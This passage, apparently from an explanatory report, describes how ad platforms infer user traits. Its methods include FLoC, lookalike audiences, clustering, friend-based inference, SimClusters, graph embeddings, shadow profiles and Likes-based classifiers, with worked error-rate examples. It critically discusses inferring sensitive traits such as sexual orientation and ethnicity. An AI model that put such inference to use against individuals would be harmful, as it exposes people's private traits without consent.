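Suppose a recipe site has the numbers (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), a news site (−0.2, −0.9, 0.6) and a toy shop (0.5, 0.4, −1.1). Somebody who visits all three has the sum (1.1, −1.0, −0.2) and the hash 100. Replacing the toy shop with a football site at (0.1, −0.3, −1.2) changes the sum to (0.7, −1.7, −0.3), but the hash is still 100.

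People who visit mostly the same sites get similar sums, so their signs tend to agree, but they often land in different cohorts. If two people each visit 20 sites and share 18 of them, each bit has an 86% chance of matching. The trial's cohorts used between 13 and 20 bits, so they would have had only a 5% to 13% chance of landing in the same cohort. Even so, according to Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC*, Google stated that FLoC achieved 95% of the conversions per dollar of cookie-based interest targeting. That figure measures purchases and other responses to ads, not whether cohort members were alike.

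The objections mostly concerned privacy. The digital rights group EFF (2021) warned that a cohort number would help trackers identify individual browsers. It also argued that an algorithm working without human direction would probably group people by traits such as ethnicity, income or mental health, and that trackers could learn what a cohort's members have in common by observing them. Google blocked cohorts whose visits to a sensitive category of site exceeded the general rate by more than 10 percentage points, which removed 792 of 33,872 cohorts. Mozilla replied that a list of sensitive categories may be incomplete, and that a cohort could look harmless overall but reveal something sensitive about its French speakers.

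*Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) tested both concerns by running the algorithm on a year of browsing from more than 90,000 US devices. Each browser gets a new cohort number every week, and a tracker can collect the sequence. More than half of the sequences were unique after three weeks and 95% after four. This is unsurprising because about 100 cohorts allow a million possible three-week sequences and 100 million four-week ones, for a sample of 305,312. The trial had over 300 times as many cohorts, which allows many more sequences.

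Berke and Calacci found that browsing differed significantly by race and income, but that FLoC grouped people by these traits no more than chance would. This counts against part of EFF's prediction. However, each of their test panels had only about 22,000 devices, far too few to recreate the trial's 33,872 cohorts, and smaller cohorts might have revealed more about these traits.

In early 2022, Google replaced FLoC with Topics. The browser picked broad interests from a person's recent browsing history and shared some of them with advertisers, occasionally adding a random one. Fortune (2024) reported that Google decided in July 2024 to keep third-party cookies in Chrome after all. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google would retire Topics, citing low adoption. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, by Chrome engineer Xiao (2025), reported that Topics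 was used on about 13% of page loads in November 2025 and 4.9% the following June. At that point, the plan was to delete its code in Chrome 152. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reported that 75% of websites still use ordinary third-party cookies.

### Lookalike audiences

A lookalike audience is built from a list of people rather than by dividing all users into groups. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) describes Facebook's version at the time. The advertiser uploads identifiers for a seed list, such as its customers, and Facebook matches them to accounts. The advertiser then picks a country and a percentage of its population, from 1% to 10%, and Facebook fills the audience with the users who have the most in common with those on the seed list.

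Platforms compute the similarity score in different ways. *Real-time Attention Based Look-alike Model for Recommender System* (2019) gives the formula for an article recommender in the Chinese app WeChat:

score = 0.3 × cosine(user, global seed vector) + 0.7 × cosine(user, local seed vector)

The global vector summarises all the seeds, while the local vector gives more weight to the seeds most relevant to the user being scored. A user with a cosine of 0.4 to the global vector and 0.9 to the local vector scores 0.75, ahead of a user with 0.7 and 0.6, who scores 0.63. The formula favours people who closely resemble one kind of seed over people who moderately resemble them all.

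Other systems train a classifier to tell seeds from non-seeds and take the users with the highest probabilities. *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation* (2023) points out that these users may not be the ones most like the seeds. If the seeds watch about two hours of cookery a week and most other people watch none, a simple classifier learns that more cookery means a higher probability, so it ranks someone who watches 30 hours above someone who watches two. According to *Finding Lookalike Customers for E-Commerce Marketing* (2023), the retailer Walmart avoids part of this problem by first searching for customers whose vectors are close to the seeds', and only then ranking them by similarity or with a classifier.

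The last step is to set the cut-off score for joining the audience. *Audience Prospecting for Dynamic-Product-Ads in Native Advertising* (2023) describes a system that scores a sample of users, plots the distribution of their highest scores, and sets the cut-off at the percentile that gives the desired audience size. The score also rises with the product's popularity, so a user can qualify partly because many other people like it.

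A percentile cutoff sets the size of the audience regardless of how closely its members resemble the seed users. In a country with 50 million users, a 1% audience contains 500,000 people even if only 50,000 closely resemble the seed list. Expanding it to 10% adds 4.5 million people, none scoring higher than anyone already included.

### How many clusters, and whether they last

Picking the k with the lowest k-means total doesn't work, because the total keeps falling as k grows. For the six people, the lowest totals for one to four clusters are 54.8, 17.3, 9.2 and 1.0, and with six clusters the total is zero. A common rule is to stop where the improvement drops sharply, which here is after two clusters.

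The silhouette score is another common guide. For each user, a is the average distance to the other members of the same cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so it is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. It averages 0.52 for the cookery split, 0.47 for the best four clusters and 0.14 for the football split.

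If a recommender uses the clusters, its designers can test different values of k directly. In Fan and colleagues' live experiments, two clusters per user lowered home-feed saves by 0.53%, four lowered them by 0.15% and seven raised them by 0.86%. Seven was the best of the three for saves, but this isn't evidence that people have seven interests.

An engineer should also check that the clusters aren't an accident of the random start. The Rand index compares two runs by the share of pairs of people that both runs put together or both keep apart. The cookery and football splits agree on six of 15 pairs, or 40%, while random groupings of the same sizes would agree on 51% on average. Agreement that low means the random start determined the clusters. Better starts can help. Fan and colleagues picked initial centres far apart and let each saved item count toward only one centre. Together, these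 changes doubled the gain in saves from 0.43% to 0.86%, though spreading out the centres alone made the results worse.

Engineers can also test how much the clusters change when new data arrives. The algorithm numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so they must first match each old cluster to the new one that shares the most members with it. If a cluster had 1,000 members in January, its best match has 900 in February, and 600 people are in both, the overlap is 600 of the 1,300 people in either cluster, or 46%. Assigning February's data to January's centres shows how much of the change comes from people's behaviour. Any further change comes from recomputing the clusters or from retraining the model that produces the vectors.

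If a group's membership overlaps little from one month to the next, a name that describes a lasting trait may be wrong, since few people stop being parents within a month. High overlap is weaker evidence that the name is right, because a stable group can still be mislabeled.

Google avoided recomputing its list of cohorts during the FLoC trial because, according to Chromium, a new list would have changed what existing cohort numbers meant. Keeping the old list preserved the cohorts' boundaries, but the people in each cohort could still change from week to week.

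### When a cluster gets a name

Suppose a population of 10,000 people includes 4,000 parents, and a cluster of 1,000 people who watch toy reviews includes 700 parents. A seller names the cluster "parents" based on what its members watch. The label is wrong for the other 300, who may be aunts, teachers or toy collectors. Precision is 70% and lift is 1.75, meaning that members are 1.75 times as likely to be parents as people in the whole population, so the segment may well be worth buying despite the wrong labels. It also leaves out 3,300 parents, or 83% of the total.

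Making the cluster tighter doesn't fix this. Even if all 1,000 people had exactly the same vector, 300 of them would still have no children, and no refinement of the clustering could separate them from the parents.

A good clustering score doesn't show that the name is right either, because the formula uses only distances. The cookery split scores 0.52 whether the seller calls Ned, Oya and Pia "cooks", "parents" or "Catholics". If Mia and Pia are the only parents among the six, the football split separates parents from non-parents perfectly, even though it scores only 0.14. The cookery cluster would then contain one parent out of three. To test the name "parents", the seller has to find out which members have children.

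A cluster's name can also be too broad or too narrow for its contents. When Fan and colleagues labelled one user's interests by hand, "beauty" covered everything from make-up to storing cosmetics, while the pins under "photography" were mostly candid pictures of young people.

A seller can accurately describe a segment of 1,000 people as "70% parents". But an advertiser that shows them all the same advertisement still treats the 300 non-parents as parents. If it then uploads the segment as the seed list for a lookalike audience, those 300 people also help determine whom the platform selects next.

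## Inferring traits from a user's social network

A platform can guess a trait from the people a user is connected to, even if nothing the user did reveals it. Most such guesses rely on homophily, the tendency of connected people to be alike. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, distinguish two causes of homophily, although the cause doesn't matter for prediction. People may prefer friends who resemble them (choice homophily), or they may mostly meet people who resemble them, for instance at school (induced homophily).

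A common measure is the homophily index:

h = friendships that a group's members have with each other / all friendships that its members have

The index is informative only when compared with the group's share of the population. If 5% of people have a trait and 20% of those people's friends share it, h is 0.20, four times what random mixing would produce. Mixing by gender is much closer to random. In Facebook data from Amherst College, half of the users were women, and 55% of women's friends were women.

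### Counting friends

The simplest method counts how many of a user's friends have the trait. Suppose 5% of people have it. Among the friends of people with the trait, 20% also have it, compared with 4% of everyone else's friends. Two of Quin's ten friends have the trait.

1. If Quin has the trait, the probability of exactly two such friends is 45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ = 0.302. (There are 45 ways to pick two friends out of ten.)
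2. If Quin doesn't have it, the probability is 45 × 0.04² × 0.96⁸ = 0.052.
3. Multiplying each by its share of the population gives 0.05 × 0.302 = 0.0151 and 0.95 × 0.052 = 0.0493.
4. The probability that Quin has the trait is 0.0151 / (0.0151 + 0.0493), or about 23%.

Two of Quin's ten friends have the trait, which is the average for people who have it themselves. Yet guessing that someone in Quin's position has the trait would be wrong 77% of the time. People without the trait outnumber those with it 19 to one, so even the small share of them with two such friends form the larger group. If three of the ten friends had the trait, the probability that Quin has it would rise to 65%. If everyone had ten friends and the platform labelled only those with three or more who have the trait, 73% of the labels would be correct (precision), but the platform would identify only 32% of the people with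 the trait (sensitivity).

This calculation assumes that once we know whether Quin has the trait, knowing one friend's trait doesn't help predict another's. But a person's friends often know each other. If the two friends who have the trait are a couple who always share it, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability falls to about 6%, barely above the base rate. The calculation also assumes that the platform knows the trait of all ten friends, but the platform can't distinguish a friend who hides the trait from one who doesn't have it.

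Two MIT students, Jernigan and Mistree, tried to infer sexual orientation from Facebook friendships in their paper *Gaydar* (*First Monday*, Volume 14, Number 10, 2009). According to the abstract, which FlowingData quotes, they analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network and found a strong correlation between a user's sexual orientation and the percentage of their friends who identified as gay men. On average, gay men had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men. Jernigan and Mistree then trained a logistic regression, a formula that converts such percentages into a probability.

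Of the men in the training data, 1,544 described themselves as straight, 21 as bisexual and 33 as gay. Even a false-positive rate of 5% would label about 77 straight men as gay, more than twice the number of gay men in the sample. The students also lacked ground truth for men who had stated no orientation. Schneier reports in *Predicting Characteristics of People by the Company they Keep* that the students could not check all their predictions, but judged the program quite accurate for men based on what they knew about people outside Facebook. This is weak evidence, because people whose orientation the students already knew may have been easier to classify than people who kept it private.

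### Label propagation

Counting fails when none of a user's friends have stated the trait. Label propagation handles this case by passing estimates through people whose trait is unknown. It keeps known labels fixed at 1 or 0 and repeatedly sets everyone else's score to the average of their friends' scores.

Take four people in a chain. Rae has the trait, Uma doesn't, and Sol and Tam, who sit between them, haven't said.

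| Round | Rae (known) | Sol | Tam | Uma (known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Final | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Sol's final score of two-thirds (0.67) is the chance that someone who starts at Sol and keeps moving to a random friend reaches Rae before Uma. It is not the probability that Sol has the trait, because the method never uses the base rate. If only 5% of people have the trait, 0.67 may be far too high. One wrong label can also make other people's scores wrong. If Rae's label should be 0, the correct scores for Sol and Tam are both 0.

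### Friends of friends

Counting and label propagation both rely on friends being alike, but friends often differ in gender. Altenburger and Ugander tested gender prediction on Facebook friendship networks from 97 US colleges, collected in September 2005, by hiding some users' genders and predicting them from the rest. They compared all their methods only on Amherst's network, where counting and label propagation both performed poorly. But the genders of friends of friends predicted a user's gender considerably better than the genders of friends did, at Amherst and across the 97 colleges.

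They attribute this to monophily, meaning that some people strongly prefer friends of one gender, regardless of their own. Suppose that for half of all men and half of all women, 80% of their friends are male, and for everyone else, 80% are female. If Vic and Wen are friends, Wen's gender doesn't help predict Vic's, because men and women have the same mix of friends on average. But if 80% of Wen's friends are men, there is an 80% chance that Vic is a man.

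Real preferences are less extreme. Altenburger and Ugander measure monophily by how much individual preferences vary beyond chance:

variance of preferences = φ × h × (1 − h)

At Amherst, φ was 0.04 for both genders. For women, h was 0.55, so the female share their friends tend to have varies with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. It is therefore not unusual for a woman's friends to tend to be 45% or 65% female. Each friend provides only a little evidence, but students have many friends. In simulated networks with monophily and no homophily, methods based on friends had no predictive power, but methods based on friends of friends still worked.

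LINK, one of the more successful methods, treats every person in the network as a yes-or-no feature ("is a friend of Wen") and learns a weight for each. It doesn't explicitly look at friends of friends. In a simplified version that predicts gender, with equal numbers of men and women, Wen's weight is approximately log[(female friends + 1) / (male friends + 1)]. If Wen has nine female friends and one male friend whose genders are known, the weight is log(10/2), or about 1.6 toward "woman", and if Wen has four of each, the weight is zero.

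Because friends of friends can reveal a trait, it is harder to hide that trait by hiding one's own friends' traits. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that friends of friends reveal hidden online traits* (2018) quotes Ugander's conclusion that there is less network privacy than researchers had thought. The tests may make prediction look easier than it is, though, because they left out everyone who hadn't disclosed a gender and then hid some of the remaining labels at random. People who choose to hide their gender may have different friends from those who don't.

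### Communities and SimClusters

Community detection looks for groups of users who have many connections to each other and few to anyone outside the group, and it needs no labels to do this. If a trait is common among the members whose traits the platform already knows, the platform can then guess that the other members share it.

Twitter, now X, developed SimClusters, which finds communities based on who follows whom. In SimClusters, producers are accounts that people follow, and consumers are the people who follow them. Most users are both. X's help page *Communities Recommendations* describes the steps for finding communities.

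1. **Build the follow matrix, A.** It has one row per consumer and one column per producer, with a 1 wherever the consumer follows the producer.
2. **Compare producers.** The similarity of two producers is the cosine between their columns. With ones and zeros, this is the number of shared followers divided by the square root of the product of their follower counts. A baker with 100 followers and a pastry chef with 400 who share 60 of them have a similarity of 60 / √(100 × 400) = 0.30. The baker and a football club with 10,000 followers who share 20 have a similarity of 0.02.
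3. **Remove weak links.** Pairs below a set threshold, such as the baker and the club, lose their connection.
4. **Find communities.** The algorithm repeatedly proposes changes to producers' communities. It accepts changes that improve the fit and sometimes accepts worse ones, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor grouping.
5. **Record the result in the "Known For" matrix, V.** Each producer belongs to at most one community. The live version covered the top 20 million producers and about 145,000 communities, an average of about 138 producers each.
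6. **Multiply A by V.** The product has one row per consumer, which describes that person's interest in each community.

Suppose a user follows the baker and the pastry chef, both in community 1, and the football club, in community 2. If each producer's affiliation counts as 1, the multiplication is:

(1, 1, 1) × [(1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1)] = (2, 1)

The real vector has about 145,000 positions, nearly all of them zero, and a further step removes small values. Unlike with a vector from a neural network, an engineer can list the accounts behind each number and see why the user scored 2.

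Limiting each producer to one community is too strict for a baker who also posts about politics. SimClusters therefore computes a second vector for each producer by comparing the producer's followers with the people interested in each community. A post's vector starts empty, and each like adds the liker's vector to it. If users with the vectors (2, 1) and (0, 3) like a post, its vector becomes (2, 4), regardless of the post's content.

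Like other clusters, these communities have no names until someone names them, and a name can be wrong for some members. For example, a community named "people with diabetes" may include a nurse who follows accounts about living with diabetes but doesn't have it.

It is unclear how much X still uses SimClusters. The rewritten main feed uses the two-tower model described earlier to find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. In June 2026 the help page still listed SimClusters similarity as one basis for recommending Communities, the groups that users themselves create and join. But the page didn't mention the rewrite, so it may describe an older system.

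### Random walks

DeepWalk and node2vec convert a network into vectors by borrowing a method for learning the meanings of words, in which words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Zhang, Yin and colleagues, in *User Profile Preserving Social Network Embedding*, explain DeepWalk. It starts at a person, moves to a random friend, then to a random friend of that friend, and writes down the names in order. After many such walks from every person, it treats each list of names as a sentence. It then trains each person's vector to predict who appears within a few steps of that person:

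probability of v near u = e^(c_v·x_u) / Σ_w e^(c_w·x_u)

Here x_u is person u's vector, and c_v is a second vector for person v, used when v appears near someone else. The denominator sums over everyone in the network. Two people who have never met can have similar vectors if walks from both tend to pass through the same people.

Node2vec changes how the walk picks its next step. Suppose the walk has just gone from Xia to Yan. It can return to Xia, move to Zoe, who is friends with both, or move to Abe, who is friends with Yan but not Xia. The weights for these moves are 1/p, 1 and 1/q. With p at 2 and q at 0.5, they are 0.5, 1 and 2, so the probabilities are 14%, 29% and 57%. A lower q sends walks further from where they started.

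The vectors contain no labels, so a platform must train a classifier on people whose trait it already knows. Zhang and colleagues did this for 1,206 friends of one Google+ user. With 1% of the friends labelled (about 12 people), a classifier using node2vec's vectors predicted the correct gender for 56% of the others, and with 10% labelled, it did so for 66%. At Hamilton College, the vectors separated students from staff with 85% to 91% accuracy. This doesn't show that staff status is easier to infer than gender, because if most users are students, a classifier that always predicts "student" also scores well.

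Zhang and colleagues proposed adding information from people's profiles. This raised the accuracy for gender from 56% to 62% when 1% of users were labelled, but by only two percentage points when 10% were labelled.

### Several kinds of connection at once

Following someone and clicking an advertisement are different kinds of connection, and DeepWalk and node2vec treat every edge alike. El-Kishky, Markovich and colleagues (2022), in *TwHIN*, describe how Twitter learned vectors from a network of more than a billion users, posts, advertisements and other items, with over 100 billion connections of different kinds. Each item has a vector, and so does each kind of connection. The score for a possible connection is:

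score = (source + connection type) · target

Suppose a user's vector is (1, 0), the vector for "follows" is (0, 0.5) and an account's vector is (0.8, 0.6). Adding the first two and taking the dot product with the third gives a score of (1, 0.5) · (0.8, 0.6) = 1.1, which Twitter's training method converts into a 75% probability that the connection is real. The method also creates fake connections by replacing one end of a real connection with a random item, and adjusts the vectors so that real connections score high and fake ones low.

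Most users follow someone, but many never click on an ad. Twitter learned vectors from follows and ad clicks together, so it could place someone who had never clicked on an ad near the ads that people with similar follows had clicked on. The company used the vectors in several products, and El-Kishky and colleagues report improvements in ad ranking, account suggestions, search and the detection of offensive posts.

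### Graph neural networks

The methods in the last two sections learn a separate vector for each person, so a newcomer has none until the system retrains or estimates one some other way. A graph neural network instead learns a rule for computing a person's vector from the person's own data and their friends' vectors. In a common version, each layer computes:

new vector = f(W₁ × own vector + W₂ × average of friends' vectors)

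W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers that the neural network learns and applies to every user, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

In the earlier example, Vic's gender is unknown and Wen is one of Vic's friends. If (1, 0) stands for a man, (0, 1) for a woman and (0, 0) for unknown, and Wen's six friends are four men, one woman and Vic, their average is (0.67, 0.17). The first layer can store this average in Wen's vector. The second layer averages the vectors of Vic's friends, including Wen's, so Vic's vector then includes information about Wen's friends. If the genders of friends don't help predict a user's gender but the genders of friends' friends do, training can set the weights accordingly, so the engineer doesn't have to know about monophily in advance.

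Training repeats this for people whose trait is known, compares the predictions with the true labels and adjusts the weights. It must hide each person's own label while predicting it. Otherwise Vic's label would reach Wen in the first layer and return to Vic in the second, and the network would learn to copy it. Each added layer brings in people further away but also averages over more people, so with too many layers everyone's vector looks much the same.

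The resources needed to run a graph neural network are an obstacle for large platforms. El-Kishky and colleagues report that their method needs only one machine with several graphics processors, while Pinterest's graph neural network, PinSage, required a much more complicated training setup.

### Profiles from follow lists

Newer research combines network vectors with what people write. SoMeR, the 2026 model described earlier, learns from posts, their timing and network links. *Towards Author-informed NLP* (Pendzel and Minkov, 2025) uses a simpler method that also works for new users. It starts with published vectors for about 200,000 popular Twitter accounts. Two accounts have similar vectors when the same people follow both. The method then averages the vectors of the popular accounts a user follows to get that user's vector.

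They tested whether this vector helps a program tell if a post's author supports or opposes something. The table shows macro-F1, a score out of 1 that combines precision and sensitivity and weights supporters and opponents equally.

| Topic | Post alone | Followed accounts alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccination | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Feminism | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
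| Joe Biden | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Bernie Sanders | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

For three of the five topics, the list of followed accounts predicted the author's opinion better than the post itself did. The feminism test used only about 50 posts, but the Biden and Sanders tests used over 300 each. Followed accounts also distinguished vegetarians and vegans from random users better than the text of their past posts did, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.72.

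Earlier work showed that classifiers can predict age, gender, ethnicity, education and political affiliation from the same vectors. Pendzel and Minkov found that opinions in their data correlated with such traits, so they warned that a program may reproduce social biases. For instance, it could misread a user's post because most people who follow similar accounts hold the opposite opinion.

### People who have not joined

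Platforms can also use network methods to infer information about people who have no account. When users upload their phone or email contacts, a platform learns which of them know a given non-user. The information a platform assembles about someone from what other people share is called a shadow profile. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) showed that friendships between members, together with members' email contacts, can reveal many of the relationships between non-members.

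Predictions about non-users are harder to test, because a researcher needs to know the non-users' actual traits. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) tested such predictions with 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a defunct social network. The profiles were numbered in the order in which people joined, so the researchers could reconstruct who was a member at an earlier time, predict the sexual orientation of people who joined later, and check the predictions against what those people eventually put in their profiles.

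The model learned from members' networks. For people who hadn't joined, it could use only their links to members who shared their contacts. Sarigol and colleagues simulated this sharing by picking 50%, 70% or 90% of members at random. Predictions improved as the network grew. When 60% of people had joined and 90% of those members shared their contacts, the model correctly classified 52% of non-members who had at least one friend in the network. Labeling everyone a heterosexual man would have done almost as well, since heterosexual men were 47% of users who stated an orientation.

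The results for smaller groups differed more from chance. In a separate test on members who hid their orientation, up to 60% of those labeled as gay women were labeled correctly (precision), 30 times the base rate of 2%, but only 2% to 4% of gay women were identified (sensitivity). With 60% precision and 4% sensitivity, a platform with a million such members would identify 800 of the 20,000 gay women among them and wrongly label about 530 other people as gay women.

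Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, repeated the historical test for sexual orientation and relationship status. He found that the effects of network size and contact sharing multiply. A simple example shows why this is plausible. If 30% of a non-user's ten friends are members and 50% of those members share their contacts, the platform learns of 1.5 friends on average. If both percentages double, it learns of six.

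In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) used a network that was still active. They randomly sampled 1,017 users and counted as friends the people each user had mentioned at least four times. They predicted that a user lived in the most common city among friends who had joined Twitter earlier and had posted from its phone app, which they took as a sign of contact sharing. The prediction was exactly right 32% of the time, and the median error was 69 km, compared with 6,309 km for guesses based on random users. That baseline is weak, though, because the random users came from around the world, and a guess that used only the friends' country would also have beaten it by a wide margin.

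All the "non-users" in the Friendster and Twitter tests eventually joined. People who never join may have fewer friends on the platform, or friends who resemble them less, so the results may not apply to them.

The studies show that a platform could build shadow profiles, but they don't show that any platform infers traits this way. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* reports that Garcia made the same point. The evidence that platforms have stored contact details is better. Garcia writes in *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks* that a Facebook bug exposed private information of six million users in 2013. Sarigol and colleagues write that the exposed information included email addresses and phone numbers taken from other people's contact lists.

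### How much contacts reveal

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, asked how much a platform could still infer about someone who deleted their account. They collected 30.9 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most. They estimated predictability, the highest share of a person's next words that any algorithm could guess correctly from earlier text.

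A person's own past posts gave an average predictability of 53%, and the past posts of eight or nine contacts alone did about as well. Bagrow and colleagues extended the trend beyond 15 contacts and estimated a limit of 60.8% from contacts' posts alone and 64.0% with the person's own posts included. The first limit is 95% of the second, so they concluded that a platform could keep 95% of its potential predictive accuracy after someone leaves.

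Much of that accuracy doesn't depend on friendship. When the researchers replaced the contacts with unrelated users, or with random posts from the same times, the limit was still 51.2%, about ten percentage points lower than with real contacts. By the same division, strangers' posts provide 80% of the potential accuracy, because people use common phrases and discuss the same news.

The study also identified each person's contacts from the people they mentioned, which a platform couldn't do for someone who had never posted. The platform would have to rely on uploaded contact lists or on who mentions the person, and might find different people. The 95% figure also can't be converted into the accuracy of a label, because it applies to predicting words rather than traits. A single word can reveal someone's religion, while thousands of correctly predicted words may reveal nothing about it.

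## Turning vectors and text into named attributes

A user vector has no entry for "parent" or "woman aged 25 to 34". To sell advertisers such categories, a platform needs another program that converts what it knows about a user into a named attribute. Traditionally, this is a classifier, which learns from users whose attributes the platform already knows. Language models can also do this by reading a user's posts or screen and writing a description.

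### How a classifier assigns a label

Take the runner at (0.9, 0.1) and the reader at (0.1, 0.9) from the earlier example. Suppose a platform wants to label gym members, and training has produced this logistic regression:

score = −2 + 3 × first number − 1 × second number

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The runner's score of 0.6 gives a probability of 65%, and the reader's score of −2.6 gives 7%. If the platform labels everyone above 50%, only the runner gets the label.

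The platform trains the formula on people whose gym membership it knows, choosing the three weights (−2, 3 and −1) that make the known answers most probable. It then applies the formula to everyone else, which produces a probability even for a user who resembles nobody in the training data.

### Where the known answers come from

Platforms get some attributes from users themselves. According to Google's *About demographic targeting*, the company may use the demographic details in a signed-in user's settings, and some websites share details that people have given them. Otherwise, Google sometimes estimates the details from activity. In its example, Sarah visits gardening sites whose readers are mostly women, so Google may add her browser to the "female" category when she is signed out. A man who visits the same sites could get the same label. Google puts people it can't classify in an "Unknown"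 category.

Questionnaires are another source. *Conf-Profile* (2025) describes a test set of 1,000 samples from a large video platform. The set includes questionnaire answers, verified by people, on gender, age, industry, occupation, education and life stage.

All these sources cover only people who answered. If most of the users who say they are parents are young, the classifier learns how young parents behave and may miss older ones. Developers usually test a classifier on answers they kept out of training, but this wouldn't reveal the problem, because those answers would also come mostly from young parents.

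### Predicting traits from Facebook Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known study of this kind. It used data from 58,466 US volunteers who had installed the Facebook app myPersonality.

1. They built a table with one row per volunteer and one column for each of 55,814 Likes (pages and other things that people had "liked"), with a 1 wherever the volunteer had liked the item.
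2. They reduced each row to 100 numbers, called components, using singular-value decomposition, a relative of matrix factorisation. For sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation they used only 30, because fewer volunteers had known answers.
3. They fitted a logistic regression for each two-way trait and a linear regression for each numeric one, such as age.
4. They split the volunteers into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

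The table shows the results for some traits with two possible values. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two groups.

| Trait | AUC | Source of the known answers |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 | Researchers looked at profile pictures |
| Male or female | 0.93 | Facebook profile |
| Gay or straight, men | 0.88 | "Interested in" field on Facebook |
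| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | Facebook profile |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | Facebook profile |
| Gay or straight, women | 0.75 | "Interested in" field on Facebook |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | 0.60 | Survey |

The 0.95 score for ethnic origin measures agreement with how volunteers looked to the researchers, not with how the volunteers would describe themselves. The tests were easier than real use in one respect, because they left out people who fit neither category. The test for sexual orientation, for example, left out people interested in both men and women, but a platform that used the classifier would still label them "gay" or "straight".

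Few of the predictions relied on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model depended on popular Likes, such as Britney Spears, that each provided a little evidence. Users therefore can't keep a trait private just by avoiding pages that reveal it.

For numeric traits, Kosinski and colleagues report the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. The volunteers' ages had a standard deviation of ten years, so the typical error for age is 10 × √(1 − 0.75²), or about 6.6 years. For openness, the same formula gives a typical error only 10% smaller than predicting the average for everyone would.

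Kosinski and colleagues point out that the 0.43 correlation for openness is close to 0.50, the correlation between two attempts at the same questionnaire by the same person. They conclude that Likes are roughly as informative as the test. But the questionnaire had only 20 questions for five traits, so it was not very precise.

Later work has found similar correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis in which correlations between digital traces and the five main personality traits ranged from 0.29 to 0.40. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans to predict their incomes, and found a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual incomes. Correlations of this size can help an advertiser choose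 among millions of people, but they provide little information about any one person.

### What an AUC means

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the trait gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose two gym members score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The member scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a member and a non-member, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

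Kosinski and colleagues write that their model correctly discriminates between gay and straight men "in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of one gay and one straight man. A platform instead has to label each person separately, and most of them don't have the trait.

In the study, 4.3% of men counted as gay. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, a common simplification, then at an AUC of 0.88 a cut-off low enough to find 80% of the gay men would also label 21% of the straight men as gay. Only about 15% of the men labelled gay would be gay. A higher cut-off that found just 20% of the gay men would raise that share to about 59%. The AUC is 0.88 in both cases because it does not depend on the cut-off or on how common the trait is.

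The AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Halving all five scores in the gym example would lower a member's 90% probability to 45%, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the scores wouldn't change.

### Why most labels for a rare trait can be wrong

Suppose 2% of 100,000 users have a trait, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

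1. The trait is present in 2,000 users, and the classifier finds 80% of them, or 1,600.
2. The other 98,000 users don't have it, and the classifier wrongly labels 5% of them, or 4,900.
3. Of the 6,500 labels, 1,600 are correct, so precision is 25%.

In general, if b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate:

precision = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The same classifier performs very differently on more common traits.

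| Base rate | True labels | False labels | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% | 12.3 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 6.4 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 1.9 |

Developers sometimes test classifiers on samples in which half the people have the trait. For this classifier, such a test would show a precision of 94%, yet three out of four labels would be wrong on the platform. Overall accuracy can mislead too. At a base rate of 2%, the classifier classifies 94.7% of users correctly, which is less than the 98% a program would get by labeling nobody.

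For rare traits, reducing false positives raises precision more than finding more true cases does. If the classifier found all 2,000 people with the trait, precision would rise only to 29%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 62%.

An advertiser may still want the 2% audience because its lift is 12. But 4,900 people are mislabeled, which is especially serious if the trait is an illness or a sexual orientation.

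### Language models that read posts

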